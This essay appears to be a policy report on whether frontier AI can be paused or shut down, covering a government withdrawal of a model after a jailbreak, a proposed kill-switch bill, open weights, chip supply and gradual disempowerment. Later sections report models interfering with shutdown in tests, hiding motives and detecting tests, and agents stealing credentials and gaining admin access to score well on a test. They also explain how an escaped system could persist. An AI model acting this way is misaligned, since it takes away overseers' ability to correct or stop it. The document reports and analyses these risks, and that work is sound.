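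Anthropic's tests suggested that this jailbreak unlocked very little new capability. Weaker models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it says government testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The company then trained a new classifier, a small separate model that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

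The withdrawal caused little disruption for most customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told them that its other models would keep working, and Fable was three days old, so few businesses could have relied on it. The company still objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak, in a statement quoted by Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. The same order would have been much more disruptive after a year of use.

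People who want AI regulated disagreed about what the episode meant. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, called the government's handling a "clown show" but was delighted because he thought the order proved that a government can pause AI (*Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*). Mowshowitz called it a fiasco that set a precedent for taking models down at 90 minutes' notice over a misunderstanding (*AI #175*).

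Shapira is right that the order removed an excuse for inaction, but it paused much less than he suggests. Anthropic kept the weights, and its American staff could keep developing the next model. The order also did nothing about the other models that could find the same flaws.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act could reach

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would replace improvised orders of this kind with a standing power. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

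After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, which would let investigators study the model and the company restore it if the order proved mistaken.

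A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, so the largest fine would take about a tenth of that revenue. A company that believed it was weeks from a decisive lead might pay the fine rather than comply. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

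The bill has several gaps:

- It covers only systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. A new company with a dangerous model and few customers would fall outside it, as would anyone who runs a model for personal, academic or other non-commercial purposes.
- The emergency power begins only once an incident has happened, so an alarming test result would not be enough.
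- The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government could answer that the test stopped being one when the agents left their closed environment.
- The actions it lists concern models in use. An order to stop inference could interrupt reinforcement learning, which relies on inference, but it would not clearly stop the initial training of a successor.

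Congress could close most of these gaps by changing a few definitions, and the bill requires the department to update some of those every year. But no American order can shut down a copy of a system in another country or on a thief's computer.

### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the ability to withdraw the model. The developer can delete its own copy, a site such as Hugging Face can remove the file, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These steps make the model harder to find but don't remove copies that people have already saved.

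Copies of a model are easy to keep. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes more equipment, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model. MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration only above 16 chips, so even under the treaty, inspectors could miss someone running an existing dangerous model.

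Anthropic's June repair reached every user because the new classifier runs on Anthropic's servers. It would not have worked on a downloaded model. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out such a filter, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

Open weights also limit how long withdrawing a hosted model can help. The strongest open models have trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Even if the true lag is twice that, an ability that a government takes off the market in January may be freely available by July. The delay still gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. But in June there was no delay for the abilities in Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, from a family of models whose developer publishes the weights, already had them.

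The permanence of published weights also protects users from arbitrary decisions. The letter to Anthropic cut off customers in other countries without a hearing, but it could not have taken away a model running on their own computers. That is a good reason for a hospital abroad to prefer open weights, and if a model is weak, being unable to recall it does little harm. The case for restriction applies to models above a dangerous capability threshold. A government could require developers to host such models for six months before publishing the weights, so that most jailbreaks and unexpected abilities are found while the models can still be withdrawn.

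### Chips can wear out, and people can forget

Governments can control chips more easily than model files. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, proponents of the hardwired pause point out that a few companies hold near-monopolies in the chip supply chain, so a small number of government orders could stop production of chips that can train models.

The existing chips would take a long time to wear out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has ten million and a fifth fail or retire every year. About half would be gone after three years, but more than a million would be left after ten, enough for ten training runs on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's. A government that wanted a faster result would have to buy the chips, lock them up or destroy them, and compensate owners who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

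Knowledge is harder to remove, because thousands of people know how to train a frontier model and much of the method is in published papers. It can still be lost. In the 2000s, the United States wanted to refurbish a type of nuclear warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Its makers had kept few records, and most of the people who understood the process had retired or left. Engineers needed years to recover the process.

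Knowledge of AI methods would probably fade more slowly than that, since much of it is in computer code, which people can copy exactly and run decades later. A new generation of researchers could also learn the methods from a strong model that stayed in use. A long halt would erode the practical skill of keeping 100,000 chips working together for months, which would slow a restart but not prevent it.

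### An economy that relies on AI

A society may be able to shut down its AI systems but depend on them too heavily to do so. How close it is to that point depends on what businesses would use instead if a model became unavailable.

Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users in early 2026, but current figures suggest most businesses do not yet depend on them. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, makes the same point with the example of its author's bank, which still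 has no chatbot that can sort out a problem with a transfer.

A halt would hurt shareholders and builders of data centres long before it hurt most users, because investors have committed much more to future AI than users have. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Reports from the summer and autumn, which relied on unnamed sources, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly $135 billion a year. Some of the four companies' spending is for ordinary cloud services, but much of it makes sense only if future AI earns far more than today's.

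Within a few years of AI becoming able to do most office work, switching it off could wreck the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 25% chance that less than three will. If the gap is closer to ten years, governments could still switch off very capable systems for some time without wrecking the economy.

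Going back to an older model is much easier than going back to human workers. Suppose a bank's 200 employees handle 10,000 requests a day, and the bank replaces 180 of them with AI. If the government withdraws the newest model, last year's version may handle most of the requests, but if it withdraws every model, the remaining 20 employees can handle only 1,000. The bank could hire more people, but every other bank would be hiring at the same time, and some former employees would have retired or forgotten how to do the work.

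TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns for businesses about losing AI systems they depend on. Under the bill, the government would consider moving users to a backup system or an earlier version, and would weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Power companies and hospitals already rehearse for blackouts, and they could rehearse for the loss of an AI model by working without it for a day and recording what failed.

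### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a more serious kind of dependence. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want.

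People could lose control gradually, through steps that can each look sensible. A company replaces managers with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so strikes and unemployment threaten it less. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the next round of replacement. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or planning a takeover, and there may never be a point at which people could see that they were about to lose control.

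Oil states show how the political part could work. A government that gets most of its money from oil instead of taxes can more easily ignore its citizens. The United States is far from that position, since taxes on people's incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. If that share fell steeply while AI profits rose, that would be an early sign that Kulveit and colleagues were right.

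Critics can point out that people have kept political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has enormous oil revenues but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, because its institutions were strong before it found oil. If AI systems did what their users asked, people could also use them to follow legislation, expose manipulation and organise.

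These objections show that the decline is avoidable, but only if people act early. Pensioners keep their influence partly because the state still relies on workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway's experience suggests that a country should strengthen its institutions before the money arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread over decades and people to move into jobs supervising it, which would leave time for correction. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most worrying if AI spreads within a few years.

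Some people in the industry already expect to give AI systems authority deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a debate over this in December 2026. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that organisations, whatever their goals, end up "bringing it about faster and giving more of oneself to it". Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, denies that AI researchers silently agree on handing over control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta opposes a "handover" and wants AI that gives everyone greater agency.

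Mowshowitz thinks most companies reject a handover but have no plan to avoid one. The evaluation group Apollo Research wants the government to require reports on how much of the relevant work companies have automated. These reports would at least let the public see authority shifting before it became hard to take back.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The theoretical argument that AI systems would resist shutdown is older than today's models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro reasoned that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. A machine built only to prove theorems would have this reason even without a survival instinct, because it could prove more theorems by staying on.

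Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this conclusion isn't inevitable. They imagine a machine that wants what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. Let U be the value to the owner of the machine's plan, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting without asking is worth the average of U. If the machine lets the owner decide, the owner stops every bad plan, so the result is worth

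average of max(U, 0)

For the machine, letting an owner with perfect judgement decide is never worth less on average than acting alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner would stop the plan if it were bad. The machine therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working.

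The benefit disappears if the owner judges badly. An owner who makes the wrong choice 40% of the time brings the value of asking down to 2, and if the owner is wrong more often than that, the machine does better by ignoring them. A machine that is certain its plan is good also gains nothing by asking. The result is least reassuring for systems far more capable than their supervisors, because such systems would often have good reason to think their supervisors are wrong. Developers also don't know how to ensure that a trained model has the goals this proof assumes.

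A system with a reason to resist shutdown may not be able to. To survive, it would have to learn that a shutdown was coming, move its weights elsewhere without anyone noticing, and find enough chips to keep running. Christiano gives about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies will have superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year.

### What models have actually done

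Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Many of the known cases come from tests that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour, and the reasons for it are disputed. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that several models had interfered with a shutdown procedure to finish their tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that a model stopped doing this when its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, which suggests it had been confused. Palisade later found that some models still interfered under clearer instructions.

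A model's cooperation in such a test is only limited evidence that it would cooperate in a real shutdown, because it may detect that the test is staged. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

The events of summer 2026 are better evidence because nobody staged them. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and gained administrator access to a computing cluster, and a system would need both abilities to resist human control. But the agents were mostly trying to score well on a test, and they did not stop OpenAI from regaining control once it understood what was happening. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

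Even simple software can be very hard to remove once it spreads. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it years after its creators had apparently abandoned it. Frontier models are easier to find in one respect, because each copy needs expensive chips rather than an ordinary laptop. An escaped system would have to hijack or rent those chips, and their owners could cut the power if they noticed. But doing so would also cut off every legitimate customer in the same building, so a cautious official might hesitate, giving the system time to copy itself again.

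### Can a pause be lifted?

Stopping might be hard to undo as well. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably mean never building it. On this account, AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the long-run improvement of chips, and by investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and bring on an "AI winter", a period when money and interest disappear, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

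Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, argued on 10 November that a permanent halt is unlikely.

The essay's own premises support a long delay better than a permanent end. Suppose compute for AI now doubles every six months because of both forces, and would double every two years with better chips alone. A hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years at the first rate and 13 at the second. The extra ten years would matter a great deal to people who are ill or old, but a delay of that length is very different from a permanent end. Earlier AI winters, in the 1970s and around 1990, also ended.

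Those AI winters came after products had disappointed buyers, whereas companies would enter a pause with products that sell. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of growth, but that delivering the benefits requires more data centres. If so, investors would still have data centres to fund. Share prices might nevertheless fall sharply, because companies are spending in the expectation of much stronger models.

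Past attempts to stop or restrain technologies ended in different ways.

| Technology | What stopped | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists suspended some experiments in 1974 | They resumed under safety rules within two years |
| Research that makes viruses more dangerous | The US government paused funding in 2014 | It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review |
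| Nuclear power in Japan | No reactors were running by September 2013 | Restarts began in 2015, but fewer than half of the reactors have returned |
| Nuclear power in Germany | The last reactors closed in 2023 | None has restarted |
| Cloning to produce a child | Dozens of countries banned it from the late 1990s | The bans remain |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Countries agreed to phase them out from 1987 | Industry switched to substitutes |

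The two research pauses ended because scientists wanted to resume and an identifiable group could approve rules for doing so. Cloning bans last partly because few people want a cloned child, and partly because many object to cloning itself, however safe it becomes. Almost nobody misses the ozone-depleting chemicals, since other products do the same jobs. But companies, armies and patients would want stronger AI, and no substitute offers the same benefits. That supports Grace's view, at least for a worldwide halt. A single country could maintain a halt much longer, as Germany has with nuclear power, particularly if it could buy AI services from abroad.

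Nuclear power shows how a long halt in development can be hard to reverse. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although no national law forbade it. Weak demand and rising costs contributed as much as fear of accidents. By the time construction resumed, the industry had lost many of its experienced builders and suppliers, and two new reactors in Georgia came into service about seven years late at more than twice the expected cost. AI development could be similarly hard to restart if a pause scattered its research teams.

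The way a company pauses can reduce that danger. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company stops work on new capabilities and moves its researchers to alignment and products. The company would keep its staff and income, and would know in advance that it will resume training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Irving admits that evidence about whether a rival is about to follow would be ambiguous, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

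Some people would save a pause for later because they fear that the public will refuse a second one if the first seems pointless. The essay *AI pause* argues that nobody can stop AI development exactly when it becomes necessary, so the danger would keep growing while the pause took effect. It also predicts that a society that had paused once would be much more likely to do so again. Events in June partly support this. The government withdrew Fable for a weak reason and restored it within three weeks, but by the end of that month it had also persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.
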